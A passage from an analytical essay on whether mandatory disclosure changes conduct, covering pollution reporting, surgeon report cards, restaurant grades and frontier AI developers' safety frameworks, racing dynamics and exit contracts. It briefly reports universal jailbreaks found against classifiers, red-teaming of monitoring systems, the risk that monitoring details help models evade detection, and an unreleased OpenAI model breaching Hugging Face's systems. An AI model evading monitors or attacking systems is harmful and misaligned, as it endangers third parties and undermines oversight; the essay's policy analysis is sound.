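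Regulators sometimes change the reporting threshold, and they can also change how much detail they require. In January 2001 the EPA lowered its threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100, which would have raised the reported total even if no plant released more lead. GAO noted that since 1995 facilities have been able to file a brief statement in place of a more detailed form, so the public may learn less from a plant that still reports.

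### Turning away the hard cases

In December 1990 New York's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary artery bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, so that hospitals wouldn't look bad for taking difficult cases. Early studies, almost all of them about New York, found large improvements in care.

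However, the adjustment can only use what is in the records, and a surgeon who has examined a patient usually knows more. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two other reasons why surgeons might avoid very sick patients. A mediocre surgeon may do almost as well as a good one on healthy patients, so operating only on them hides the difference. Published rates also often rest on a small number of operations, so a few unlucky deaths could put a good surgeon at the bottom of the rankings. In one survey the paper cites, 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

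Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients who need an operation. Eighty are fairly healthy and have a 2 percent chance of dying after it, and twenty are very sick and have a 15 percent chance. If the surgeon operates on everybody, an average of 4.6 patients die. If the surgeon refuses the twenty very sick patients, they get drug treatment instead, and 25 percent of them die. The surgeon's published death rate for the operation then falls from 4.6 percent to 2 percent, while average deaths among the 100 patients rise from 4.6 to 6.6.

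To test whether something like this had happened, Dranove and colleagues studied people who might have needed surgery, whether or not they got it. They used Medicare records of elderly patients admitted with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, and patients almost always stay at the hospital that first receives them, so surgeons have little say over who is in this group. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states. They measured how ill patients had been by the amount spent on their hospital care in the year before admission.

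Between 1990 and 1994, that earlier spending fell by 7 percent among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and stayed flat among those in other states. Among heart attack patients, it rose by 8 or 9 percent in both groups of states. Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania were therefore operating on healthier people, although the population at risk hadn't become healthier.

Dranove and colleagues also reproduced the favorable result. Among patients who had the operation, the report cards seemed to have reduced deaths within a year by about one percentage point. But among all heart attack patients, deaths rose by about 0.45 of a point from a base of 33 percent, a statistically marginal increase. The evidence on heart failure is much firmer. Patients who had been in hospital the year before their heart attack were the worst affected. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2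 points from a base of 9.4 percent, and spending on their care also rose.

The report cards did some good. Teaching hospitals, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for good hospitals, treated a larger share of the sickest patients, and healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. The data cover at most the first four years, so care may have improved later. But counting only the operations would have missed most of the harm.

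Part of the problem may have been that the two states reported deaths by operation. California and Wisconsin reported them by illness, so a hospital couldn't improve its figures just by refusing to operate. Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign that surgeons there had shifted towards healthier patients, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 of a percentage point relative to states without report cards. This is only a hint, because they hadn't expected those reports, which used cruder data, to affect treatment much. Still, it suggests that a manufacturer should have to account for every product it sold. If it must publish the failure rate only among products it tested, it can improve the rate by not testing the ones that worry it.

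### Inspectors who grade more generously

Publicity can also affect whoever does the measuring. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county, which already inspected restaurants, began issuing them hygiene grade cards to display in their windows so that customers could see the results.

Average inspection scores had been stable at around 75 percent and then climbed to 90. The 2003 study mentioned earlier, Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, attributed an increase of about 5 percent to the cards. It also found that restaurants with an A took in 5 percent more revenue than those with a B. Owners therefore had as good a reason to argue with the inspector as to clean their kitchens.

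Jin and Leslie recognised that inspectors might have become more lenient, so they looked for evidence that inspectors couldn't influence. They concluded from the 20 percent fall in hospital admissions that restaurants really had become cleaner.

Looking at admissions was a sensible check, but the rest of California was a poor comparison for Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records from 5 years to 26 and added the cases of illness that Californian doctors and laboratories must report by law. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California, peaking around 1994. The main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. Egg producers adopted stricter safety practices in response, and salmonella then declined across the region for several years. Northern California hadn't had the outbreak, so it had no such decline.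 In 1998, the rate of reported salmonella fell by 41 percent in Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants, and by 20 percent in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test by applying the 2003 method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy at the time. They found an "effect" of about the same size. The method also relied on the assumption that foodborne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but they were moving in opposite directions. After Ho and colleagues corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the benefit disappeared.

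In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie maintained that there was a decline relative to the rest of California but found it insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, give good reasons to doubt this. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the decline began years before the cards. Inspectors also visited each of Los Angeles's more than 20,000 restaurants only once or twice a year, yet the supposed benefit appeared in full across the region in the first quarter of 1998.

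The higher scores are now harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine them, so their work doesn't show that inspectors became lenient, but it removes the main evidence against leniency. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors grew more lenient. It also cites an earlier article by Daniel Ho. *Fudging the nudge* found that grading led to grade inflation in San Diego and that New York's inspectors scored restaurants inconsistently.

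A regulator could test for leniency directly by sending a second inspector to a random sample of restaurants without revealing the first score. If the second inspector's scores don't count towards a grade, neither the inspector nor the owner has much reason to inflate them. Health outcomes are also a useful check if there are enough cases. Los Angeles averaged only 213 salmonella hospitalisations a year in the late 1990s, but 1,701 laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which is one reason the confirmed illnesses were the better measure.

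### Moving the harm out of sight

A firm with several sites can improve its reported figures by moving work from a site that reports to one that doesn't. Since 2010 the EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required facilities that emit more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions, which the agency publishes. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) found that power plants required to report reduced their emission rates by 7 percent. Plants owned by listed companies made larger cuts, which suggests pressure from shareholders or the public.

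But some firms owned both plants that had to report and plants that were exempt, and these firms moved emissions to the exempt plants. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary of the research, reports that emissions rose by 25 percent or more at some small exempt plants. In another version of the study, the reduction no longer holds when the researchers measure emissions across whole firms.

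Suppose a firm has a large plant that emits 100 units and a small exempt plant that emits 20. It shifts some generation from the large plant to the small one, so the large plant's emissions fall to 93 and the small plant's rise to 25. The published figure falls by 7 percent, but the firm's total falls only from 120 to 118, or less than 2 percent. An evaluator who used the small plant as a control would overstate the effect even more, because a 7 percent fall at one plant and a 25 percent rise at the other would look like an effect of 32 percentage points. Unlike general deterrence, displacement makes a disclosure duty look more effective than it is, because it raises emissions in the control group.

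Other research on the same programme is more encouraging. Tomar's study, discussed earlier, covered many industries as well as electricity. In its first year, the programme applied to more than 6,200 facilities, which produced roughly half of all American emissions. Writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023), Tomar reports that American facilities reduced their emissions by 7.9 percent in the two years after the figures became public. Tomar used Canadian facilities, which had been disclosing since 2004, as the control group. American firms hadn't simply cut production or moved it abroad, and firms new to reporting increased their capital spending, which is consistent with buying cleaner equipment.

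Both studies may be right. A Canadian control group avoids the distortion in the power plant example, but it wouldn't reveal a shift from large American plants to small ones. Such shifts are also probably easier in electricity than in cement, because electricity customers on the same grid can't tell which plant supplied them.

Detecting displacement requires counting sites that don't report, ideally by covering every site the firm owns and any suppliers that took over its dirtiest work. If records for those sites don't exist, air or water readings for the whole area can help, as they did in the experiment on Chinese polluters.

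### Policies that nobody follows

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan used the term decoupling for a gap between the policy an organisation shows outsiders and what it does in practice. They argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect them, whether or not the rules help with the work. Following such rules closely might get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the rules separate from the work and avoid inspections that would expose the gap.

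Nils Brunsson's *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) explains why a gap between what an organisation says and what it does can last. An organisation often answers to people who want incompatible things, and it can satisfy some with statements and others with actions. For example, a company whose critics want longer tests and whose investors want an early launch can announce a testing policy to satisfy the critics and still launch early to satisfy the investors.

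Share buybacks are convenient for studying decoupling because outsiders can later check whether a company bought the shares. In 2001 James Westphal and Edward Zajac reported that many large American companies had announced buyback plans, which investors tend to welcome, without carrying them out. They found this more often at companies where the chief executive had more power over the board.

The Chinese experiment with retail investors is a milder example. The companies asked for disclosure increased it the most but reduced their breaches the least. The extra disclosure had some substance, but anyone who counted only disclosures would have concluded that this request worked best.

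The best check is to examine a case where following the policy would have gone against the company's interests. If a company says it tests every product for six weeks, an investigator can pick the launch it was most eager to make and ask for the testers' timesheets. She can also ask which launches the policy has delayed. A company that can't name one may still be following its policy, since its products may all have been ready on time. But it would be a little surprising if twenty launches in a fast-moving market had gone by without a delay.

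### When disclosure makes advice worse

In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether clients are better off when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, such as a commission on what he recommends. Participants in their experiment estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers could examine the jar more closely, but some had a reason to exaggerate because they earned more when the participant's estimate was high.

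Advisers exaggerated more when the participants knew about this incentive. These participants discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their estimates were worse than those of participants who had no warning. The researchers suggested that advisers may inflate their advice to compensate for the discounting they expect, and may also feel that people who have had fair warning can look after themselves.

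Later experiments suggest that this result depends on the setting. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure made advisers more self-serving when listeners could not punish them, but reduced the bias when listeners could impose a sanction. Sunita Sah reported in 2019 that disclosure could improve advice when advisers worked under a professional norm of putting the client first.

Church and Kuang's result fits the evidence on workplaces and pollution, where publicity worked best when somebody could penalize the conduct. Participants in the coin-guessing experiment could only try to adjust for the adviser's bias, and few people know how much to adjust. Counting how many advisers have signed a disclosure form is therefore a very weak check on their advice. A better check is to compare their recommendations with those that an adviser with no stake makes to similar clients.

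### A checklist for a claimed success

Suppose a law makes firms publish how many days they tested each product. Two years later the average has risen from 9 days to 30, and the minister calls the law a success. The table lists what to check before agreeing with her and, for each check, an invented finding that would weaken her claim.

| What to check | Question to ask | Finding that would weaken the claim |
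|---|---|---|
| Independent outcome data | Do customers find fewer serious defects, according to records the firms don't control? | Defects are as common as before |
| Comparison group | What happened to testing at similar firms outside the law? | Their average rose from 9 days to 28 |
| Stable definitions | Does a "day of testing" still mean the same thing? | Firms now count nights when automated checks run unattended |
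| Units outside the duty | What happened to products that firms don't have to report? | Firms launch their riskiest products as exempt "trial versions" |
| Persistence | Did later launches get as much time? | The average fell to 12 days once newspapers lost interest |
| Rival causes | What else changed in those two years? | A shortage of parts delayed every launch |

The definitions and exempt products are usually the easiest to check, because an analyst can often do so by comparing the old and new reporting rules. Saving the old versions helps because institutions can change their own standards as well as their figures, as when an AI developer edits its safety framework without announcing it.

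A comparison group is usually the hardest part of an evaluation to supply afterwards. In the earlier example of safety violations, including one cut the apparent effect by nearly half. The restaurant case shows that a comparison group can be large and still be the wrong one. An evaluator should check whether the two groups followed similar trends for several years before the disclosure duty began, and then run a placebo test on a place or a year without the duty.

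Effects can also fade or grow. Ho and colleagues cite research on published school grades, which affected house prices at first but less over time, partly because a school's grade varied a good deal by chance. The heart surgery results might have changed in the other direction as hospitals had more time to improve. An evaluation after one year can't distinguish a lasting change from a burst of effort before the first report.

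A scandal that leads to a disclosure law often prompts other responses that could also change conduct. Jin and Leslie acknowledged in their exchange with Ho and colleagues that media attention, political pressure and educational efforts in Los Angeles could each have affected the results. Any of these might have made kitchens cleaner even without grade cards. It can therefore be reasonable to claim that the whole response to the scandal worked, even when it isn't reasonable to credit the disclosure duty alone.

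When good outcome data don't exist, an evaluator can look for losses or expenses that a firm would have no reason to accept if it had only changed its reports, such as the coal mines' lost output. A firm that really tests for 30 days should have a larger wage bill for testers, later launches or more defects to repair before release. If it reports three weeks of extra testing but shows none of these changes, the evaluator should ask to see the testers' records.

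## Checking whether the conditions hold at AI developers

Frontier developers have partly disclosed in their safety frameworks how far their precautions depend on their competitors, which critics in most industries have to guess.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before releasing one. A "Critical" model could create an unprecedented kind of threat, so OpenAI promises safeguards during development. Severe harm here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

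OpenAI makes an exception if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

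OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens its account of the exception with the statement that "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line. The conditions that follow it limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, as some invented scores show. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless rival releases a similar model with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI and any other developer with the same exception could go down to 4, but not to 3, because their safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. Developers that follow the rule therefore can't keep lowering one another's safeguards without limit, but how low they may go still depends on the least careful company in the industry.

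The reasoning behind the exception is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusal prevents less harm than it otherwise would. But if the danger is that a model will do damage without anyone directing it to, a second badly controlled model adds to the risk. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might rule out lower safeguards in that case, though OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

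Rivals can also affect a decision without OpenAI invoking the exception. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. An outsider would have to look for evidence of this in the reasons OpenAI publishes for a release.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI was to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards to a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in that text that it expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, so the rewrite isn't evidence of a retreat. But OpenAI began the rewrite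 when the rule might soon have required it to halt Astra's development, which is a good reason to compare the two versions line by line.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.0 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

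*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the new policy has two lists. One sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. For example, once models reach certain levels of capability, developers should make a strong case that they aren't adding much to the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic promises to push for these recommendations. It doesn't promise to follow them alone or unconditionally, although it had presented some of them as its own commitments in the previous policy. The other list contains what Anthropic promises to do regardless.

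A critic could read the gap between the lists as an admission of weakness, or as more honest than a pledge Anthropic might have broken under pressure. The diagnosis is much the same either way. A company that says what everyone should do, but declines to promise to do it alone, has plainly considered acting differently. Anthropic's conduct in these areas is strategic, and more arguments about the danger are unlikely to change it, because Anthropic already makes those arguments.

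Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also keeps changing. The July edition lists four revisions since February and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### The calls to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment.

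These calls don't show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or merely lack assurance, since a company in either position would prefer joint restraint. The pledges are a little more informative. If accepting evaluators were a prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI would have done best to let Anthropic accept them alone. Instead it promised to follow, as a company in an assurance game would. But Altman may also have thought that a public refusal would look bad, and accepting evaluators hurts a company far less than a slower launch. Neither company promised to be the first to slow development, the more demanding part of the proposal.

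OpenAI's exception for careless rivals also looks more like an assurance game, because OpenAI says it will keep strong safeguards as long as other developers do. But a promise is weaker evidence than conduct. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra lets critics observe conduct, because rivals may now have some extra time, which they could use to run longer tests or to take OpenAI's customers.

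Embedded evaluators could help in either case. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a small precedent. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This was useful to Anthropic, but if evaluators report only to a company's own managers, its competitors will remain as suspicious as before.

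In early October 2026 the pledges were less than a month old, so they were still only statements. They will become practice when each company has named its evaluators, let them see models before release, and allowed them to publish findings it dislikes. It would be even stronger evidence if a company delayed a launch because an evaluator objected.

The calls may also be self-interested. A company that is ahead can protect its lead by asking everyone to slow down, and rules that a rich developer can afford may ruin a small one. A company also gives up nothing by asking if it expects others to refuse, because it can then keep racing and blame them. Sincere worry and self-interest can coincide, so the motive may be impossible to establish. Critics can learn more by asking whether the company supports terms that would hurt it, such as a limit that applies to its own next model as well as to those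 of companies trying to catch up.

### When knowing more about rivals raises the risk

An agreement to slow down requires developers to know something about each other, but some kinds of knowledge could make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this can happen in a simple model where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

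Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a level of precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with precautions of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

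Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three levels of knowledge. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its precautions by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so its expected payoff rises by *εse*/*μ*. But the cut adds a risk of *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and the teams settle at that level of safety, or at complete safety if the formula gives more than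 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team only needs to move fast enough to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it sets its level of precaution at its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the level of precaution is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

The table gives the overall chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas. Differences in skill can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution when *μ* is 2, but only half as much when *μ* is 0.5.

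| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, and complete ignorance is safest in every row. But developers already know about their own models, so a disclosure law can only move them from the third column towards the fourth. That move raises the risk in the race between two bitter rivals with much to gain from skill, and lowers it in the race where enmity is milder and recklessness does more to help a developer win.

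The condition that Semafor reported in Anthropic's policy resembles the behaviour of the leading team in the model, which can take more precautions the further ahead it is. Otherwise, the model differs greatly from the real industry. It has one race and one winner, with no customers, regulators or penalties, and the teams can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a possible solution, and suggest that joint projects and shared technology could reduce enmity.

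The teams in that model can learn about each other's capabilities but never about each other's precautions. Yet in an assurance game, reliable news that a rival is testing thoroughly can lead a firm to do the same. A disclosure duty should therefore treat information about capabilities differently from information about precautions.

Charnock and colleagues examine disclosure about models that developers use inside their own companies, for example to help with AI research. They warn that if a developer reveals a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own research. They suggest giving such figures to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality, and publishing only summaries. Disclosing good safety practices, they argue, may instead encourage competitors to improve theirs, because developers may want to be the "best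 in class".

When disclosure is voluntary, AI companies seem to publish the more dangerous kind of information, which is about what their models can do. Anthropic disclosed benchmark results for its Mythos model before releasing it, and reported that staff who used a preview became four times as productive on average. Such news attracts customers but also alarms competitors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, lists safety practices and pre-release testing among the areas where the public lacks information.

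The two kinds can't always be separated. A report that a company's safeguards failed to stop its model from breaking into a bank would also reveal to rivals that the model can break into banks. Details of how a company monitors its models could help attackers, or the models themselves, avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues would again publish a summary and give the details to trusted outsiders. But a vague summary won't reassure a suspicious rival. The number of days testers had with the finished model is better to publish, since it gives away very little about what the model can do.

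### Journalists as a substitute for regulators

Information about safety can also influence AI developers through the people who buy their products. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) uses evolutionary game theory to study whether commentators, such as journalists, can make developers careful. In the model, developers choose whether to build safe products, regulators choose whether to enforce the rules, commentators choose whether to investigate a product before recommending it, and users choose whether to follow the recommendations.

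With the researchers' usual figures, a developer earns 4 when a user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs 0.5. If a commentator has investigated and the user listens, a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns nothing. If the commentator only guesses and is right half the time, a safe developer earns 1.5 on average and an unsafe one earns 2, unless a regulator is enforcing the rules. Developers therefore make their products safe when reporting is accurate, even without enforcement, but skip the safety work when reporting is guesswork and no regulator steps in.

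Balabanova and colleagues also consider commentators who investigate the regulators rather than the developers. If that reporting is accurate, trust and safe products spread in most cases, but not when enforcement is very expensive and users gain a little even from unsafe AI.

Commentators must find it worthwhile to investigate AI developers. Suppose a correct recommendation earns a commentator one point of reputation, a wrong one loses a point, guesses are wrong half the time, and investigating takes effort equivalent to 0.5 points. If every user listens, investigating gains the commentator 1 point more than guessing on average, which justifies the effort. If only 40 percent listen, it gains 0.4 points more, and the commentator does better to guess. Balabanova and colleagues find that accurate reporting collapses, and unsafe development increases, when commentators gain little by being right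 and lose little by being wrong.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models AI development without a regulator. Users can pay for an outlet that is usually right or follow a free one that guesses. In the standard case, the paid outlet is right 90 percent of the time, adoption is worth 0.4 to a developer, and safety costs 0.1. With these payoffs, safety is more profitable only if more than about 31 percent of users follow the paid outlet.

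Once nearly all products are safe, users can stop paying for good journalism and adopt every product. Developers then start cutting corners on safety until good journalism becomes valuable again. The outcome also depends on the industry's starting mix of strategies. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes, and 38.6 percent ended with no safe developers and no users willing to adopt. In simulations, smaller groups could escape that state when people sometimes tried a new strategy at random.

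Both models assume that an unsafe product hurts the person who uses it. This fits a chatbot that leaks its users' conversations or gives them bad medical advice, but not an AI model that helps its user attack somebody else. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out harm to society at large. Customers might happily buy a product that mainly endangers strangers, even if journalists report the danger well. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during tests, so the attack didn't depend on any customer's decision about those models.

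### Who can make unsafe conduct costly

Balabanova and colleagues used modelling partly because clear and abundant data on how different regulatory mechanisms affect AI don't yet exist. The evidence on real audiences is uneven.

Employees can observe the most. Testers know how many days they had, and OpenAI's framework entitles employees to ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits. They can resign, refuse work or talk to reporters, and a developer can't quickly replace people with rare skills. The public learned about OpenAI's shortened tests because insiders talked to the Financial Times. But the two employees who reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring were told that the tests had to move quickly. OpenAI's leadership can overrule even the advisory group. Workers seem to have been the audience that made OSHA's press releases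 effective, mostly where unions were strong. Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear protection for whistleblowers, which would make it less risky for a single engineer to speak.

Business customers can see how well a model works and what it costs, but they mostly have to rely on what the developer publishes about its safety. They can move their contracts to a competitor, and a large customer could demand proof of testing, much as Starbucks punished the flavouring manufacturer by leaving. They have good reason to do this over leaked data or unreliable answers, but much less reason to pay for a lower risk of a biological attack, since lowering that risk would hardly affect their own bills. The clearest cases that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give of companies yielding to media pressure, such as Google's after its search engine suggested putting glue on pizza, concern ordinary consumers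 and visible faults, so they aren't evidence that business customers will punish a developer for a hidden catastrophic risk.

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of money, so investors can make misconduct very expensive. They may not want to, because an early launch brings in revenue, while much of the damage from a disaster would fall on people who own no shares. Some investors would also struggle to notice a problem. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose investors could easily miss news about one model's tests amid news about its search and advertising businesses, just as Berkshire Hathaway's size could have hidden its mines. Shareholders did react to reports of danger at mines, but assuming they would react the same way to AI developers would be unwise without comparable evidence.

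Governments have already changed some safety practices at AI developers, mostly by invitation. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. They did so without a penalty, presumably because they wanted to know about the weaknesses. Invited testers have less power when a company would prefer not to know or can't spare the time. In those cases a regulator needs a legal right to information and the power to impose a penalty, which new laws in California and Europe partly provide.

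Rivals are the audience most likely to understand a developer's disclosures. They can try a competitor's product on the day it comes out, but they can't see how long anyone tested it. They can take customers from a slow developer, which is the pressure critics are trying to offset. They can also copy good ideas. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for which risks to track. Published policies can evidently spread between developers, though copying a policy doesn't show that a developer also adopted the practice.

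### How AI developers differ from mines

The mine study is among the best evidence that disclosure can change dangerous conduct, so we should check how far its findings apply to AI developers.

| | Mines | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of harm | About 1.45 serious injuries per 200,000 hours of work at covered mines | Minor faults are common, but the severe harms in safety frameworks are too rare to count |
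| Independent measurement | Government inspectors issue citations | Developers run most tests themselves, and outsiders often need an invitation |
| Who bears the harm | Miners, who work for the company | Users for some faults, and strangers for the worst harms |
| Number of firms | 151 companies under the duty, with thousands of other mines for comparison | A handful, all watching each other |

The percentages can't be used to predict how much disclosure would improve AI safety, because there is no regular count of injuries and no large group of similar developers outside the law for comparison. Bommasani and colleagues recommend systems for reporting adverse events, which could collect smaller failures and near misses that would be frequent enough to analyse. But a rise in reports might mean more failures or more honest reporting, so an investigator would still need to check a sample independently.

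The role of workers applies only partly to AI developers. A miner who demands a safer mine is protecting himself, whereas an AI tester usually has to be willing to take a risk to protect strangers, as some clearly are. Testers also have more bargaining power than most miners, as long as other companies want to hire them.

The added cost at coal mines was around 0.9 percent of revenue, whereas an AI developer that delays its main product for several months could lose much more. A loss of reputation that was enough to change how a mine operated may therefore not be enough to change a launch date. Critics have a better chance with precautions that cost little, such as longer logs, better monitoring or a second team of testers working in parallel.

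The finding about where information appears is more promising. Like the mine owners, an AI developer could gather scattered records into one regular report that its chief executive has to sign. The report could include its testing times, known failures and departures from its own framework.

General deterrence could also work on AI developers, although there are so few of them that there are fewer others to deter. Workplaces responded to a story about a nearby OSHA target in their own industry, and every frontier developer will hear about a scandal at another. Whether it then tests more or hides more probably depends on what happened to the company involved in the scandal.

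Tactics that improve a report without improving conduct carry over most easily to AI developers. Power companies moved emissions to plants that didn't have to report them. Similarly, if a developer has to disclose only when it releases a model to the public, it could delay the release and use the model internally in the meantime. Charnock and colleagues point out that such internal use currently gets limited outside oversight. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face's systems was unreleased.

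## What public criticism has changed at AI developers

Testers and engineers know the most about how a developer handles safety, but they can warn outsiders only if they are free to talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI could keep them quiet after they left.

### A contract that silenced former staff

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms that OpenAI set for departing employees. Willison (2024), a blogger on software and AI, quoted the main points the same day. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

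Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who helped lead its research on controlling very advanced AI, had both left the company on the Tuesday of the week the story came out. On Saturday, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the provision on cancelling equity and that he hadn't known about it, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. "Vested equity is vested equity", he wrote in a post that *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. Vox then obtained documents with Altman's signature that gave the company broad power over employees' equity, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that he hadn't known.

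On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it hadn't cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A spokesperson told CNBC, in a report on NBC Los Angeles's website, that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

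The reversal came only six days after the story, so publicity is the best explanation. The two departures had probably hurt morale, but they gave OpenAI no obvious reason to rewrite a contract that hardly anyone outside the company knew about. Its lawyers may have worried that the terms wouldn't hold up in court, but they could have worried about that a week earlier, and the problem became urgent only once the terms were public.

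The criticism probably worked mainly through OpenAI's own staff. Customers had little reason to care about an exit contract, but current employees with equity had just learned that it threatened their own pay. Bloomberg reported that employees had been raising concerns since the Vox story, and OpenAI told both current and former staff about the change. This resembles the workplace safety evidence, in which publicity worked where workers could put pressure on their employer.

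OpenAI lost very little from the change at the time. It didn't delay a product, and if Altman was right that the company had never taken back anyone's equity, OpenAI only gave up a threat. It may lose more later, because lifting a ban on criticism makes outsiders more likely to hear about anything else the company does wrong, which raises the expected penalty for future misconduct. A year later the Financial Times found eight people willing to talk about shortened safety tests, though outsiders don't know whether the old terms would have kept any of them quiet.

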